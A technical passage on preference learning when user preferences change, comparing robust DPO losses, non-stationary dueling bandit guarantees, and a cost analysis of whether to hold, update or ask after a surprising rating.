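In ordinary DPO, an answer affects training in proportion to 1 − p, so surprising answers have the most influence. The new loss multiplies that weight by

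(1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

The table shows the resulting weight for an answer that the learner gave only a 5 per cent chance, and for a close call.

| Estimated flip chance ε | Weight of a surprising answer (p = 0.05) | Weight of a close call (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.03 | −0.20 |

Suppose a person who has reliably preferred short replies changes their mind and picks the long one every week. The learner starts out giving the short reply a 95 per cent chance of being picked, and each answer moves its estimated difference in reward by the weight in the formula. With the ordinary loss, its estimate favours the long reply after 4 answers. With ε fixed at 0.1 this takes 8 answers, and with ε = 0.3 it takes 24, nearly half a year. Protecting against slips slows the learner most just after the change.

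Learning ε from the data could make the delay worse. This person's surprising answers all involve replies of different lengths, and length difference is one of the features used to predict a flip. The second model could therefore estimate that labels on such pairs are usually wrong, with ε above 0.5. The weight would then be negative, and each choice of a long reply would train the reward model to score short ones higher.

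Two earlier robust losses, cDPO and rDPO, do not have this effect. Both assume the same flip rate ε everywhere, and cDPO subtracts a constant from ordinary DPO's weight while rDPO adds one. With ε = 0.1, the surprising answer gets a weight of 0.85 under cDPO and 1.08 under rDPO, close to the 0.95 it gets under ordinary DPO.

The method of Xu and colleagues works well when the labels really are corrupted. They flipped 40 per cent of the UltraFeedback training labels and tested on clean ones. Llama-3.1-8B reached 79 per cent accuracy with their loss, 67 per cent with the next best method and 65 per cent with DPO. But they chose which labels to flip using a rule based on features of the replies, and they assumed in testing that the original labels were still right. If they had treated the flipped labels as a new preference and tested on those, the same behaviour would have counted as a failure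 to adapt.

More data is another remedy for random errors. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that with well-separated preferences and enough data, a model's error stays near zero even at high flip rates, provided the flip rate is below one half by a margin that shrinks as the data grows. Discounting reduces the amount of data, so it weakens this protection. After a complete reversal, however, old answers act like flipped labels. In the UltraFeedback example with a switch at period 81, old answers make up 80 per cent of the data at equal weights, so more data of the same mixture would only reinforce the old preference. Discounting with γ = 0.95 reduces their share of the weight to 35 per cent, which is below one half.

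### Choosing between options while preferences change

The methods so far learn from whatever comparisons they receive. In the dueling bandit problem, the learner also chooses what to compare. In each round it shows two of K options, sees which one the person prefers, and incurs regret when the options it showed are worse than the current best. It therefore has to keep checking options it rejected earlier, in case preferences have changed.

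No method can guarantee low regret if the best option may change in every round, so the guarantees depend on how much preferences change. The first algorithms for changing preferences, from 2022, had to be given the amount of change in advance. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2023) removed that requirement. Its algorithm drops options that lose too often, but at random times it brings all of them back for a trial, with long trials rarer than short ones. When every option has lost too often at some point, the algorithm restarts, since this indicates that the best option has changed. The guarantee depends only on changes in the best option, so two poor options could swap places every round without affecting it.

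*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) compares the known guarantees. The table lists the main ones without constants or logarithmic factors. T is the number of rounds and S is the number of relevant changes, which the papers count slightly differently.

| Algorithm | Best option means | Regret grows like | Needs to know S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gupta, 2022 | Beats every other option | √(SKT) | Yes |
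| Kleine Buening and Saha | Beats every other option | K√(ST) | No |
| Suk and Agarwal | Wins most often against a random option | (SKT²)^(1/3) | No |

An earlier paper by Suk and Agarwal reached √(SKT) without knowing S, but only when the options have a consistent ranking, as in the Bradley-Terry model. For linear rewards, *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) describes similar progress, including a sliding-window method that adapts to an unknown amount of change.

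These guarantees are useful only for very long runs. With two options, 100 weekly questions and one change, the regret can't exceed 50, because each round adds at most one half. The bound of Kleine Buening and Saha is more than 2,700 if its unspecified constant is set to 1. Their algorithm must also be given the total number of rounds in advance. A developer with one user can still retest rejected options occasionally, as the algorithm does, but without relying on the guarantee.

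### When to ask, hold or update

The weekly example shows how to make this choice for a single surprising rating. The learner's estimate is 6, with the usual variance of 0.105 before the next rating. Suppose that, in addition to slow drift, each week has a 1 per cent chance of a lasting jump with a variance of 4, so a typical jump is about 2 points. The developer has three options.

- Hold: apply the ordinary gain of 0.095.
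- Update: treat the change as a jump and apply a gain of 0.80.
- Ask: collect one more rating of the same thing on another day, then hold or update.

The penalties have to be in the same units, so let one extra question have a penalty of 1. Holding the old estimate after a real jump has a penalty of 50, because the assistant serves an outdated preference for a while. Updating after a mere slip also has a penalty of 50. The chance of a jump depends on the prior odds and on how well each explanation predicts the rating. For a rating of 3, the forecast error has a variance of 1.105 without a jump and 5.105 with one, which makes the rating 11 times as likely after a jump. Since the prior odds were 1 to 99, the chance of a jump is still only 10 per cent.

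| New rating | Chance of a jump | Cost of holding | Cost of updating | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 1.0 | 49 | 1.9 | Hold |
| 3 | 10% | 5.1 | 45 | 4.5 | Ask |
| 2 | 58% | 29 | 21 | 6.9 | Ask |
| 1 | 97% | 49 | 1.5 | 1.9 | Update |

The decision to ask for a second rating should account for the mistakes that would remain after it. If the first rating was 2, a second 2 raises the probability of a jump above 99 per cent, while a 6 lowers it to 6 per cent. Asking helps most when the learner is nearly undecided about whether to update. After a first rating of 4, even a fairly low second rating would not justify an update, so asking would rarely change what the learner does.

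The best choice depends on which mistake is worse. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice had told her assistant to refuse requests for unhealthy food, and wrongly dropping that instruction could do more harm than keeping it too long. If the penalty for a wrong update is 250 instead of 50, the learner should hold after a rating of 3 and ask after a rating of 2 or 1. The best choice also depends on how often jumps are assumed to happen. If they happen once in 1,000 weeks, the chance of a jump after a rating of 2 is 12 per cent instead of 58 per cent.

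The second question shouldn't mention the earlier answers, since a reminder could influence the reply. After the person answers, the assistant can ask why. A short explanation might reveal a misread scale or a new deadline, which more ratings alone would not identify.
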